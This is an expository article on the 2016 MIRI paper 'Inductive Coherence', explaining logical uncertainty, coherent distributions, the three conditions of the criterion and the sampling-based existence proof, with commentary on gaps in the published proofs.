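# Inductive coherence: the 2016 criterion for probabilities over mathematical statements by Garrabrant, Fallenstein, Demski and Soares

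## Why coherent probabilities cannot express doubt about a computation

Inductive coherence is a criterion for algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. *Inductive Coherence* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant, Benya Fallenstein, Abram Demski and Nate Soares, defines the criterion and constructs an algorithm that meets it. They did the work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the mathematics of reasoning with the aim of making AI systems reliable. They posted a first version in April 2016 under the title "Uniform Coherence" and the final version in October 2016. Garrabrant also used the older name in the 2015 forum posts where he worked out the idea.

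### Uncertainty about what already follows

Quicksort and mergesort are two standard procedures for sorting a list. Suppose a programmer has to choose one of them for a particular dataset. She knows that quicksort is usually faster, which is some evidence, but not proof, that it will be faster on this dataset. She could find out by running both programs, but that would use up the time she hoped to save. The example comes from MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems*, which announced the result in April 2016.

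The programmer has both programs and the data, and the answer follows from them, but she has not worked it out. This is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a statement whose truth follows from what one already knows. It differs from empirical uncertainty, such as uncertainty about what is behind a closed door, which standard probability theory models well. An earlier MIRI paper by Soares and Fallenstein dealt with logical uncertainty. Its abstract, in MIRI's *New report* (2015), describes a reasoner who knows a programming language and a program but not what the program outputs.

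Mathematicians often face this kind of uncertainty and even assign probabilities to it. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) gives the example of a very large number N that nobody has tested for divisors. By the prime number theorem, a reasonable probability that N is prime is about 1/ln N, or roughly 1 in 230 for a number near 10¹⁰⁰. Nothing here is random, since N is either prime or not and a mechanical procedure would decide which. It is hard to explain why 1 in 230 is a better answer than 1 in 2 when the only fully correct answers are 0 and 1.

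### Theories, theorems and coherent distributions

Garrabrant and his co-authors use formal logic because it can state claims about programs precisely, such as "this computation will halt and produce a number larger than 7". They fix a theory T, which is a set of axioms. The usual example is Peano Arithmetic (PA), a list of basic axioms about the whole numbers, addition, multiplication and proof by induction. T proves a sentence if the sentence has a proof from the axioms, and the sentence is then called a theorem of T. T refutes a sentence if it proves the sentence's negation. A sentence that T neither proves nor refutes is undecidable in T. Gödel's incompleteness theorems show that the sentence expressing PA's own consistency, meaning that no contradiction follows from its axioms, is undecidable in PA.

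A distribution over sentences is a function P that gives each sentence φ a number P(φ) between 0 and 1. It is coherent with respect to T if it satisfies these conditions:

- If φ is a theorem of T, then P(φ) = 1.
- If T proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

The first version of the paper listed three conditions, and the final version still has the words "the following three conditions" but lists only these two. The omission is harmless. *Logical Induction* (2016), a later MIRI paper by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, lists three conditions when it cites the same background result, and the additional one is that a refutable sentence must get probability 0. That follows from the other two. A sentence and its negation are never both true, and "φ or not φ" is a theorem, so P(φ) + P(not φ) = 1. If "not φ" is a theorem, its probability is 1, so P(φ) = 0.

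The same reasoning shows that provably equivalent sentences must have equal probabilities. If T proves that φ and ψ are equivalent, then it proves that exactly one of φ and "not ψ" holds, so P(φ) + P(not ψ) = 1. But P(ψ) + P(not ψ) = 1 as well, so P(φ) = P(ψ). A coherent distribution must assign equal probabilities even if the proof of equivalence is too long for anyone to print.

### Gaifman's theorem and a small case

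In *Concerning measures in first order calculi* (1964), the logician Haim Gaifman published a theorem that describes all the distributions that satisfy this definition. The theorem uses the notion of a complete consistent extension of T, which is a consistent set of sentences that contains T and settles every sentence as true or false, including those that T leaves open.

Spreading a total weight of 1 over such extensions, and letting P(φ) be the combined weight of those that contain φ, gives a coherent distribution. Every extension contains all the theorems, so theorems get probability 1. No extension contains two sentences that T proves incompatible, so the probabilities of such sentences add. Gaifman showed that every coherent distribution is a weighted mixture of this kind. (There are infinitely many extensions, so "weight" strictly means a probability measure on the set of them.) Yuan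 states the theorem in terms of models, the mathematical structures in which the axioms hold. P(φ) is then the chance that φ is true in a model drawn at random. The theorem is also useful for constructing distributions. Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, call it standard practice to put probabilities on interpretations first and then carry them over to sentences.

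Let T be PA, and let C be the undecidable sentence "PA is consistent". A coherent distribution may give C the probability 0.6, so that the extensions containing C carry 0.6 of the weight and those containing its negation carry 0.4. This value is a free choice, but it restricts the probabilities of other sentences. For example, let D be the stronger sentence "PA with C as an added axiom is consistent". D implies C, so every extension that contains D also contains C, and D can have a probability of at most 0.6.

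Let f be a computer program, and let "f(7) = 0" be the sentence that f halts on input 7 with output 0. Suppose that f does halt on 7, after however many steps. The run is then a finite list of machine states, each following from the one before by a fixed rule. PA can check such a list, so the record of the run amounts to a proof of what the output is. If the output is 0, "f(7) = 0" is a theorem, so every extension contains it and P("f(7) = 0") = 1. If the output is anything else, PA refutes the sentence, so no extension contains it and the probability is 0. A value such as 0.6 is possible only if f runs forever on 7 and PA cannot prove that it does.

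A coherent distribution can therefore express doubt about some programs that never finish, but not about programs that do. Both sorting programs finish, so the claim that quicksort takes fewer steps than mergesort on the given list must have probability 0 or 1. The same is true of the claim that a given number near 10¹⁰⁰ is prime, so the number theorist's answer of 1 in 230 violates coherence even though it is the sensible one.

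This defect is usually called logical omniscience. The theory assumes that a reasoner already believes every consequence of their beliefs, but real people fall well short of that. *Logical Prior Probability* (Demski, 2012) repeats Gaifman's example of Marin Mersenne, who believed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime, a claim refuted in 1903. Mersenne was a reasonable man, yet this belief, combined with his other beliefs about multiplication and primes, implies that 0 = 1.

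Updating on new information does not help either. As Yuan describes, someone who accepts PA and later also accepts C can condition on C, which removes the extensions in which PA is inconsistent and raises the probability of C from 0.6 to 1. But running f and conditioning on its output changes no probabilities, because the distribution gave that output probability 1 from the start. Garrabrant and his co-authors therefore interpret a coherent distribution as the final state of knowledge of a reasoner who has thought forever.

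### Why no program computes a coherent distribution

No program can compute that final state, even slowly, though one might still want it as an ideal. Garrabrant and colleagues treat this as familiar and only outline the reason, but a short diagonal argument, of a kind common in computability theory, makes it precise.

Suppose a program could compute P(φ) for every sentence φ, where P is coherent with respect to PA. Then one could write a second program, d, that computes P("d outputs 0") and outputs 1 if the value is above one half, and 0 otherwise. (A program can refer to its own text by a standard construction.) Because P is computable, d halts, so PA proves what d outputs. If d outputs 1, coherence requires P("d outputs 0") to be 0, but d outputs 1 only when that value is above one half. If d outputs 0, coherence requires the value to be 1, but d outputs 0 only when the value is one half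 or less. Both cases are contradictory, so no program can compute such a P.

More time or faster hardware would not change this. Anyone who wants an algorithm to compute probabilities has to give up coherence for its outputs and find a weaker condition for them to satisfy.

### Approximation schemes

Demski's 2012 paper offered a way around the obstacle. He defined a coherent distribution using a random process that builds a theory sentence by sentence, and showed that a program could approach the distribution's values without ever computing them exactly. The 2016 paper turns this into a general definition. An approximation scheme is a Turing machine M (the standard mathematical model of a computer program) that takes a whole number n and a sentence φ and outputs a rational number M_n(φ) between 0 and 1. Here n is the stage of the calculation. M may run longer at later stages, and its estimates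 may improve.

The scheme M approximates a distribution P if, for each fixed sentence φ, M_n(φ) converges to P(φ) as n grows. M is coherent in the limit if these limits exist for all sentences and together form a coherent distribution. The program d does not prevent this. It can look up M_n("d outputs 0") for some particular n and make that estimate wrong, but M can run d at a later stage and use the result. However, M gives no indication that the estimate for a given sentence has stopped changing.

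Coherence in the limit is attainable, but it barely constrains the probabilities at any particular stage. Suppose f(7) outputs 0 after a million steps, and M at stage n can run programs for n steps. M may assign 0.9 to both "f(7) = 0" and "f(7) = 1" at every stage up to the millionth, even though the two are incompatible, and then switch to 1 and 0, which are the correct limits. This scheme doesn't help the programmer with her two sorting procedures, because the estimate becomes informative only once M has done the computation she was trying to avoid.

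Two natural repairs fail. We cannot require every M_n to be coherent, because for a fixed n, M_n is a computable function and the diagonal argument applies to it. Demski's own approach required only that M_n give probability 1 to each theorem with a proof of length n or less. Garrabrant and his co-authors object that this still has the original problem, since M can assign any probability to a sentence until n reaches the length of its shortest proof.

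Demski's scheme may do better than the definition requires. He observed that his approximation treats unprovable sentences and sentences whose proofs are too long to find in the same way, according to how well they fit the evidence so far. The probability of a general law would thus tend to rise as more of its instances were confirmed, even before the program found the proof. But he added that this could not be made precise without further assumptions about the approximation, and he did not present his distribution as a full solution to logical omniscience. A condition on the finite stages themselves was still missing, one strong enough to exclude the scheme with its two values of 0.9 and weak enough for a program to satisfy.

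### From Demski's paper to the 2016 criterion

Demski wrote his paper at the Institute for Creative Technologies. By January 2015, MIRI had put the problem on its agenda with the paper by Soares and Fallenstein, who wrote in the abstract that no satisfactory theory of such reasoning yet existed. Later that year, Garrabrant's series of forum posts, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* (2015), introduced the change of approach that led to inductive coherence.

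In the introduction to the series, Garrabrant lists earlier attempts to make the problem tractable. Some people assigned probabilities only to undecidable sentences, some assumed omniscience about only a finite set of sentences or deductive rules, and others tried to make sense of worlds in which a mathematical falsehood holds. All of these approaches keep some logical omniscience because it makes a system predictable enough to prove theorems about. Garrabrant instead proposed to get theorems by letting a program run forever and asking whether its probabilities eventually become good.

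Any program that searches through all proofs will eventually be right about every sentence that has a proof or a refutation, so the proposal as stated seems empty, with the same weakness as coherence in the limit. Garrabrant's answer was to make the questions harder as the program gets more time. He took an infinite sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … and looked at the probability the program gives to the nth sentence at stage n, instead of following one sentence through all the stages. If the sentences become difficult fast enough, the program never catches up by brute calculation and needs some other way to assign good probabilities along the sequence.

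The series used this device for two purposes. The first was to learn how often sentences of a given type are true, which is the subject of *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016). The second was to make the estimates respect logical relations between sentences before the program has found the proofs. Garrabrant defined uniform coherence for this second purpose in a post of August 2015, and soon revised the definition to make it more general and to let readers start on the problem with no other background. A further post presented a modification of Demski's distribution that draws random Turing machines instead of random sentences. Garrabrant had developed it with Fallenstein and Demski the year before. The series later included a proof that this modified distribution has a uniformly coherent approximation, and the 2016 paper grew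 out of these posts.

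## The authors' case: three conditions and what follows from them

### Errors that never die out

Let f be a program that takes a whole number n and outputs 0, outputs 1 or runs forever. Suppose it never halts on n in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. For each n, PA proves that "f(n) = 0" and "f(n) = 1" are not both true, because a program has at most one output. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues use such a program as their guiding example in *Uniform Coherence* (2016), the first version of the paper. They want a scheme that gives the two sentences probabilities summing to at most 1 before it has time to run f on n.

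Coherence in the limit does not guarantee that, because the earlier trick of giving 0.9 to two incompatible sentences can be applied to all inputs at once. We can change any scheme that is coherent in the limit, such as Demski's, so that for each k it gives both "f(k) = 0" and "f(k) = 1" the value 0.9 at every stage before 2ᵏ, then returns to its original estimates from stage 2ᵏ on. This changes the estimates for any one sentence at only finitely many stages, so the limits stay the same and the changed scheme is still coherent in the limit. At stage 20, it has corrected the sentences about f(1) to f(4) but still gives 0.9 to those about f(5) and everything after. The scheme eventually corrects each mistake, but at every stage n its probabilities for the two sentences about f(n) sum to 1.8, because n is smaller than 2ⁿ.

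Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, have the same complaint about coherent probabilities that a program can compute only in the limit. Statisticians also rely on limits, but they usually have some guarantee about how fast their estimates converge. These probabilities have no such guarantee, and the three authors call them "wholly unsatisfying".

The spoiled scheme fails in the values M_n(φ_n), which it assigns to the nth sentence at the nth stage. Garrabrant and his co-authors therefore put their conditions on these values, which his forum series had already proposed examining.

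### Sequences that a machine can list quickly

The conditions cannot apply to every sequence of sentences, because some sequences are much harder to write down than others. Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … quickly computable if one Turing machine outputs all its sentences in order and reaches φ_n within a number of steps polynomial in n, such as n² or n⁵. The sequence "f(1) = 0", "f(2) = 0", "f(3) = 0", … qualifies because the machine can write each number into a template without running f. If a sequence is quickly computable, so is the sequence of its negations. A sequence that repeats one sentence forever also qualifies.

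*Logical Induction* explains why matching the nth sentence with the nth stage does little harm, even though the choice looks arbitrary. If a machine can quickly list φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, it can also quickly list φ₂, φ₄, φ₆, … or φ₁, φ₄, φ₉, …. A guarantee for all quickly computable sequences therefore covers φ_{2n} and φ_{n²} at stage n, as well as φ_n.

### The definition

Write ⊥ for a fixed contradiction, such as 0 = 1. An approximation scheme M is inductively coherent with respect to T if it satisfies three conditions:

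1. Contradiction: M_n(⊥) tends to 0 as n grows.
2. Chains: if φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … is quickly computable and T proves for every n that φ_n implies φ_(n+1), then M_n(φ_n) converges to some value.
3. Partitions: if three sequences φ_n, ψ_n and χ_n are quickly computable and T proves for every n that exactly one of φ_n, ψ_n and χ_n is true, then M_n(φ_n) + M_n(ψ_n) + M_n(χ_n) tends to 1.

T must prove each instance, but it doesn't need a single proof that covers all n. The lengths of the proofs may grow arbitrarily fast.

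To apply the partition condition to f, let χ_n be the sentence "f(n) outputs neither 0 nor 1". For every n, PA proves that exactly one of "f(n) = 0", "f(n) = 1" and χ_n is true, so the sum of their probabilities at stage n must approach 1 as n grows. Since probabilities are never negative, the first two cannot keep summing to 1.8, so the spoiled scheme violates the condition. They may still sum to 1.01 at stage 1,000, as long as the excess over 1 tends to 0. MIRI's description of a good reasoner as giving such claims probabilities that "sum to at most 1" is therefore slightly stronger than what the condition guarantees.

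Suppose that f in fact halts on every input. Then χ_n is refutable for every n and, as the next results show, its probability tends to 0. The probabilities of the two outputs must therefore sum to nearly 1, but the condition does not determine how M divides that total between them.

### Theorems and equivalent sentences

Most of the paper's consequences come from choosing the right partition. If every φ_n is a theorem, then exactly one of φ_n, ⊥ and ⊥ is true, because the contradiction may occupy two of the three places. The partition condition gives

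M_n(φ_n) + 2M_n(⊥) → 1,

and the contradiction condition removes the second term. So M_n(φ_n) tends to 1 for every quickly computable sequence of theorems, which is Theorem 2 of the paper.

For instance, suppose that f adds up the numbers from 1 to 2ⁿ one at a time and outputs 0 if the total is even and 1 if it is odd. The total is 2ⁿ(2ⁿ + 1)/2, by the schoolbook formula, which is even for every n from 2 on. A machine can use this to list the theorems "f(2) = 0", "f(3) = 0", "f(4) = 0", … without doing the long additions, so M's probability for "f(n) = 0" at stage n must tend to 1. Here the formula also yields a general proof in PA, but M's probability would have to tend to 1 even if nobody could prove the pattern in general, provided that it never failed.

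Putting φ_n, its negation and ⊥ into the partition condition shows that M_n(φ_n) + M_n(not φ_n) tends to 1. It follows that quickly listed refutable sentences get probabilities tending to 0. Theorem 1, about equivalent sentences, takes one more step. If T proves for every n that φ_n and ψ_n are equivalent, then exactly one of ψ_n, "not φ_n" and ⊥ is true, so M_n(ψ_n) + M_n(not φ_n) also tends to 1. Subtracting one sum from the other leaves

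M_n(φ_n) − M_n(ψ_n) → 0.

The two probabilities come together, though neither of them has to settle down.

The partition condition is limited to three sentences for convenience. Theorem 3 extends it to any fixed number of sequences by joining two sentences with "or" and treating them as one. Suppose exactly one of four sentences a, b, c and d is true. Then the probabilities of a, b and "c or d" sum to nearly 1, and so do those of c, d and "neither c nor d". Adding these two sums and subtracting the probabilities of "c or d" and "neither c nor d", which also sum to nearly 1, shows that the probabilities of the four sentences sum to nearly 1.

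### What "not much later" means

Garrabrant and his co-authors summarise their requirement by saying that M must recognise a pattern "not much later" than the Turing machine that lists it. "Later" refers to the stage n, not to computing time. They note that computing M_n(φ) for a single sentence may take exponential time or longer.

A variant of the earlier argument with the program d shows that M_n(φ) must take more than polynomial time to compute. Let h be a program that, on input n, computes M_n("h(n) = 0") and outputs 1 if the value is above one half and 0 otherwise. If M_n ran in polynomial time, so would h, and a machine could quickly list the true sentence about h(n) for every n, and also the false one. By Theorem 2, the probabilities of the true sentences would then have to tend to 1 and those of the false ones to 0. But by construction, "h(n) = 0" gets a probability above one half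 exactly when it is false. An inductively coherent scheme must therefore do much more computation at stage n than the machines whose patterns it has to match.

Even so, M cannot meet the conditions by calculation alone. However long M runs at stage n, some programs take far longer, and the conditions also cover quickly computable sequences of statements about those programs.

The older name "uniform coherence" came from comparing individual sentences with whole sequences. Under coherence in the limit, each theorem has its own stage after which its probability stays above 0.99, and the stage numbers may grow as fast as the proof lengths. Under the new definition, each quickly computable sequence of theorems has a number N such that, for every n beyond N, the nth theorem has probability above 0.99 at stage n. N may differ between sequences, and the definition sets no limit on its size.

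### The purpose of the chain condition

None of these results used the chain condition, which adds something only when a chain contains undecidable sentences. If T can prove or refute every sentence in the chain, the other two conditions already imply the chain condition. Either all the sentences are refutable and their probabilities tend to 0, or all are theorems from some point on and their probabilities tend to 1.

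Let C again be the sentence "PA is consistent". PA with C added as an axiom and PA with "not C" added are both consistent, so by the existence proof each has an inductively coherent scheme. A combined scheme can use the one for C at even stages and the one for "not C" at odd stages. It still satisfies the contradiction and partition conditions for PA, since both theories prove everything that PA proves. But its probability for C swings forever between values near 1 and values near 0.

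The chain condition excludes this combined scheme, because the sequence C, C, C, … is quickly computable and C implies C. The same argument applies to any sentence φ, so M_n(φ) always converges, and we write P(φ) for the limit. P is also coherent. Applying Theorem 2 to a constant sequence shows that every theorem has probability 1. If T proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then exactly one of φ, ψ and "neither" is true, and comparing this partition with the one formed by "φ or ψ" and its negation gives P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ). This proves Theorem 5, which states that every inductively coherent scheme is coherent in the limit. The spoiled scheme shows that the converse is false.

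Theorem 4 shows that M_n(φ_n), the probability given to the nth sentence at stage n, tends to 0 for any quickly computable infinite sequence of mutually exclusive sentences. An example is "g outputs 1", "g outputs 2", "g outputs 3", … for a program g that may or may not halt. In a single coherent distribution, the probabilities of such sentences sum to at most 1, so they must tend to 0. This alone doesn't prove the theorem, because each M_n(φ_n) comes from a different stage, and a scheme whose estimates kept drifting might give each φ_n a high probability at stage n.

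For the proof, let ψ_n be the sentence "φ₁ or φ₂ or … or φ_n". Each ψ_n implies the next, so by the chain condition M_n(ψ_n) converges to some number p, and M_n(not ψ_n) therefore converges to 1 − p. Exactly one of ψ_(n−1), φ_n and "not ψ_n" is true, because either one of the earlier sentences holds, or the nth does, or none of them do. Their probabilities at stage n sum to nearly 1. If M_n(ψ_(n−1)) also tends to p, then M_n(φ_n) must tend to 0, because p and 1 − p already sum to 1.

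The published proof does not address that last "if". The chain condition guarantees that M_n(ψ_(n−1)) converges, but possibly to a number other than p. We can close the gap by applying the condition to the slower chain ψ₂, ψ₂, ψ₄, ψ₄, ψ₆, ψ₆, …, arranged so that stage n uses ψ_n when n is even and ψ_(n−1) when n is odd. The values along this chain must also converge to a single limit, so the two numbers are equal.

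### Certainty about instances and doubt about the rule

When Garrabrant first proposed a definition, he used the example of the sentences "No proof in PA of length up to n derives a contradiction", for n = 1, 2, 3, …. If PA is consistent, each of these sentences is a theorem, since there are only finitely many candidate proofs of a given length and PA can check them all. The number of candidates grows exponentially with n, but the sentences themselves are easy to write down, so by Theorem 2 the probability of the nth sentence at stage n tends to 1.

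C is the claim that all of these sentences hold, yet its probability may converge to 0.6, with the other 0.4 on extensions that contain "not C". Such an extension contains the claim that a proof of a contradiction exists, along with the claims that no such proof has length 1, that none has length 2, and so on. These claims are consistent, although they sound absurd together, because a proof can use only finitely many of them and no finite number of them contradicts "not C".

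The difference is easy to miss. A commenter on the forum post in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* took the definition to imply belief in every true sentence and suspected a mistake. Someone pointed out in reply that certainty about the instances does not imply certainty about the universal claim, and the commenter withdrew the objection.

One might still want M to become certain of C, since it ends up certain of every instance. *Logical Induction* calls this property Gaifman inductivity. A reasoner has it if the probability it assigns to a true universal claim approaches 1 as it sees more and more of the claim's instances. No computable scheme with coherent limits can have this property.

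Mercier and colleagues prove a version of this for universal claims of every complexity. Suppose that P is coherent with respect to PA, and that the probability of "some x has property A" is always the limit of the probabilities that one of the numbers 0 to n has it. If a computation can check the property and some number has it, PA proves this and the sentence has probability 1. If no number has it, PA refutes every finite case, so the limit is 0. P therefore agrees with the truth on sentences of this form, and also on their negations, which are universal claims. The same reasoning then applies to sentences with two layers of "some" and "every", then three, and so on, so P gives probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. But Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences. An arithmetical formula can describe the limits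 of a computable scheme, so P cannot be such a limit.

Even the modest form of the property, restricted to universal claims whose instances a computation can check, conflicts with computability and coherent limits. A 2013 report by Will Sawin and Demski, which MIRI released in 2014, shows that if a computable scheme converges to certainty on every true claim of this kind and has some plausible coherence properties, it must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true sentences of the form "for every x there is a y such that …". So the lasting doubt about C is not an oversight in the three conditions. A scheme can be certain of some universal claims that PA does not prove, but it cannot be certain of all the true ones and keep coherent limits.

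### The two definitions of August 2015

The conditions had two earlier forms. In the definition that Garrabrant posted on 14 August 2015, the machine gave each sentence a single probability, with no separate stages at which to revise it. The running time depended on the sentence's position in a fixed list. Garrabrant defined convergence for a sentence by looking at longer and longer equivalents of it. In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* he formed these by repeatedly putting "not not" in front of the sentence, which moved it further down the list each time. The definition also fixed in advance how fast a machine had to recognise the members of a sequence for the sequence to count as quickly computable.

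By 23 August he had replaced this with a version that separates the time spent computing from the sentence's place in the list. A "logical predictor" keeps printing batches of sentences with probabilities. Its current estimate for a sentence is the latest one it has printed, or one half if there is none. Other machines, called sentence enumerators, print sentences at their own speeds. The conditions compare the predictor's estimates after t batches with the latest sentence an enumerator has finished by time t. They are otherwise close to the three conditions of 2016.

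This version has no polynomial bound. The predictor gets more time to respond to a pattern that takes longer to write down. The 2016 paper brought back an explicit time limit, but it loses little by doing so, because a machine can turn any computable sequence into a quickly computable one by repeating each sentence until the next is ready. The three conditions therefore also cover slow patterns, but at later stages.

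When Garrabrant posted the revised definition, he left open whether any predictor satisfied it. He posted a proof that the modified Demski prior satisfies it on 23 August in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*. The proof was mainly Fallenstein's work.

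## The existence proof: sampling machines that list sentences

The modified Demski prior, P*, is a coherent distribution. Garrabrant and colleagues construct an approximation scheme for it, M*, and prove that M* meets all three conditions.

### Drawing programs instead of sentences

Demski builds a theory by drawing random sentences one at a time. A simple random grammar generates each sentence symbol by symbol, so short sentences come up more often than long ones. The process goes on forever, keeping a sentence only if it is consistent with those kept so far. The probability of φ is the chance that the process eventually keeps φ. *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* (Hahn, 2013) describes a version in which each additional symbol halves a sentence's chance of coming up.

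The 2016 construction draws programs. It uses a universal Turing machine U, which can run any program written on its input tape, and fills that tape with fair coin tosses. A particular program of k bits then comes up with probability 2^(−k), so short programs are the likeliest. U can only move forward on its output tape, so it never erases anything, and its output can be read as a finite or infinite list of sentences. Algorithm 1 builds a random theory T* from such lists:

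1. Start with T* equal to T.
2. Fill the input tape with fresh random bits and take the whole list of sentences that U would ever output.
3. If the list as a whole is consistent with T*, add all of it to T*. Otherwise discard all of it.
4. Go back to step 2.

P*(φ) is the probability that T* eventually contains φ.

P* is coherent by the following argument. For any sentence φ, one program outputs only φ and another outputs only "not φ". With probability 1, both come up again and again. When the program for φ first comes up, the algorithm adds φ unless T* already refutes it. If T* does refute it, the algorithm adds "not φ" the next time the program for "not φ" comes up. T* therefore ends up containing either φ or "not φ". It also stays consistent, because a proof of a contradiction uses only finitely many sentences, so they would all have been in T* at some finite step, which the algorithm's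 check prevents. So T* is a complete consistent extension of T with probability 1, and by Gaifman's theorem P* is coherent.

If φ is consistent with T and a program of k bits outputs φ alone, then P*(φ) is at least 2^(−k), because that program may be the first one sampled. The undecidable sentence C, "PA is consistent", and its negation both have a positive lower bound of this kind, so P*(C) is strictly between 0 and 1. Its exact value depends on the choice of U.

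No program can compute P*, because the diagonal argument with the program d applies to every coherent distribution. The obstacle in Algorithm 1 is the consistency test in step 3, since a search for contradictions in a consistent set never ends. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* notes that this step needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any given program ever stops.

### What can block an infinite list

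Demski's process can also draw a sentence about a whole list, such as "every output of machine R is true", if its language can express the truth of R's outputs. Demski's process and the one that draws programs still differ in what can block the list, even though this sentence is only a little longer than a description of R.

Let C be the sentence "For every n, no proof in PA of length up to n derives a contradiction", and let R be a machine that lists the instances of C. Assume that PA is consistent, so that every instance is a theorem. Demski's process may draw "not C" early on and keep it, because "not C" is consistent with PA. The process must then discard C. Its theory will still come to contain each of R's sentences, because they are theorems, but an algorithm that approximates the process in finite time can no longer get them all at once by accepting C.

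Suppose that Algorithm 1 has added "not C" to T* and then draws R. It discards R only if R's sentences contradict T*. Proving a contradiction would use only finitely many of R's sentences, and T* is consistent with any finite set of theorems. The algorithm therefore accepts the whole list, and T* becomes one of the odd but consistent theories that contain "not C" along with every instance of C. In general, the algorithm discards a machine only if T* contradicts some finite set of its outputs, so it never discards a machine that lists only theorems.

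This means the proof for M* does not carry over to Demski's own approximation, but it doesn't prove that the approximation violates the three conditions.

Lists also help with PA, which has infinitely many axioms because induction needs a separate one for each property of numbers. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, points out that Demski's prior treats the induction axioms independently and so gives probability zero to all of them being true. This argument assumes that sentences use only the vocabulary of arithmetic, because with extra symbols a single sentence can imply all the induction axioms. A short program can list every axiom of PA, so Algorithm 1 would accept them all with positive probability even if it started from no axioms.

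### A version that a program can run

Algorithm 2 replaces each endless task in Algorithm 1 with a task limited by 2ⁿ. Its main part, Claims_n, works as follows at stage n:

1. Let Φ be the set of the first n axioms of T.
2. Take 2ⁿ random strings of 2ⁿ bits each.
3. For each string in turn, run U on it for 2ⁿ steps and collect the sentences it outputs. (U can't read more than 2ⁿ bits in that time, so the strings are long enough.)
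4. Add these sentences to Φ if a test called Con_n accepts the enlarged set. Otherwise discard them.

M*_n(φ) is the probability that the final Φ contains φ. This number is deterministic. A program can compute it exactly by running Claims_n on every possible set of strings and counting how often φ ends up in Φ.

Con_n rejects a set if a proof of length 2ⁿ or less derives a contradiction from it. This test alone can leave a sentence φ unsettled. Suppose one proof of length 2ⁿ derives a contradiction from Φ and φ, and another of the same length derives one from Φ and "not φ". Then Φ is itself inconsistent, but the proof of this has to combine the other two and may be longer than 2ⁿ. If it is, Con_n would accept Φ but reject it with either φ or "not φ" added.

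A second rule prevents this. If Con_n rejects both S with φ added and S with "not φ" added, for some φ of length up to 2ⁿ, it must also reject S and every set that contains S. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* made this an assumption about a proof checker K, which had to find the contradiction in the smaller set in the same amount of time. K also had far more time, since at stage t it ran for a tower of t twos steps, which is 16 for t = 3, 65,536 for t = 4 and 2^65,536 for t = 5.

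The printed code for the second rule appears never to finish. To check a set, it goes through all the subsets, and for the empty subset it checks {φ} and {not φ} for each short sentence φ. But {φ} also has the empty subset, so checking {φ} requires checking {φ} again. We can avoid the loop by reading the code as defining the smallest family of rejected sets that satisfies both rules. A program can find this family by starting with the sets that have short proofs of contradiction and applying the second rule until it yields nothing new. This process ends because only finitely many sentences are short enough to matter.

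On this reading, Con_n also finds some contradictions whose proofs are much longer than 2ⁿ. It can do this when a proof has a huge number of lines, each a short sentence. If we keep the lines before a given one and negate that line, a contradiction follows in a few steps, so Con_n rejects the resulting set. It also rejects the set that contains the whole proof, so it can work backwards from the last line, removing one line at a time, until it rejects the set the proof started from. The record of a long computation that uses little memory is a proof of this kind.

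The proof that M* works relies on two facts about Con_n. Con_n never rejects a consistent set, since both rules apply only to inconsistent sets, and it rejects every inconsistent set from some stage on.

### Lists of theorems

Theorem 6 states that M* is inductively coherent and approximates P*. The argument comes from a proof Fallenstein posted on a forum in 2015, which drew on discussions with Jessica Taylor, another MIRI researcher. The paper divides the argument into six lemmas.

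For Lemma 1, which covers theorems, let R be any machine that quickly lists theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, and suppose its program is 20 bits long. Each random string has about a one in a million chance of starting with this program. Stage 20 has about a million strings, so R has a 63% chance of appearing at least once. At stage 24, the expected number of appearances is 16, and the chance that R is missing is about one in ten million. For large n, R reaches φ_n well within the 2ⁿ steps allowed, because it needs only polynomial time.

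R must also pass the test. Φ may already contain sentences from earlier strings that contradict T, even if Con_n has not yet detected the contradiction. Adding R's theorems could shorten the proof of that contradiction, and Con_n would then reject R even though the earlier sentences caused it.

To rule this out, we choose N₀ so that R is very likely to be among the first 2^(N₀) strings. If a combination of these strings' outputs is inconsistent with T, a finite proof shows it, and Con_n rejects the combination from some stage on. There are only finitely many combinations, so there is a stage N₁ by which, with high probability, Con_n can reject every inconsistent one. At later stages, whatever Φ contains when the algorithm reaches R is consistent with T. Adding theorems keeps Φ consistent, so Con_n accepts R and φ_n enters Φ. We can make the probability of all this as close to 1 as we like,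 so M*_n(φ_n) tends to 1.

The printed proof uses combinations of the first 2^(N₁) strings. That makes the choice of N₁ circular, because a larger N₁ brings in more strings whose contradictions must be found. Limiting the combinations to the first 2^(N₀) strings repairs the argument. The repaired argument also shows that, for any fixed number of strings, Algorithm 2 eventually keeps and discards the same ones as Algorithm 1.

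### Exactly one of φ_n and its negation

The partition condition also covers sentences that are not theorems. T* may contradict some of the sentences in such a sequence, and then a machine that lists them all does not help. Lemma 2 therefore relies on programs that each output a single sentence. One fixed program can read a number n from the tape and output only φ_n. Writing n in a form that U can read takes about 2 log₂ n bits, so a random string makes U output φ_n in this way with probability at least 1/(2ᵏn²), where k is the length of the fixed part. A similar program outputs "not φ_n".

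The chance per string shrinks as n grows, but the number of strings grows much faster. If k is 20, the expected number of strings that name φ_n is 2ⁿ/(2²⁰n²). This is 0.0025 at n = 20, 1.1 at n = 30 and 655 at n = 40. With probability tending to 1, then, both programs come up. (The bound printed in the paper is for the chance that at least one of them does, but the chance that both do has the same limit.)

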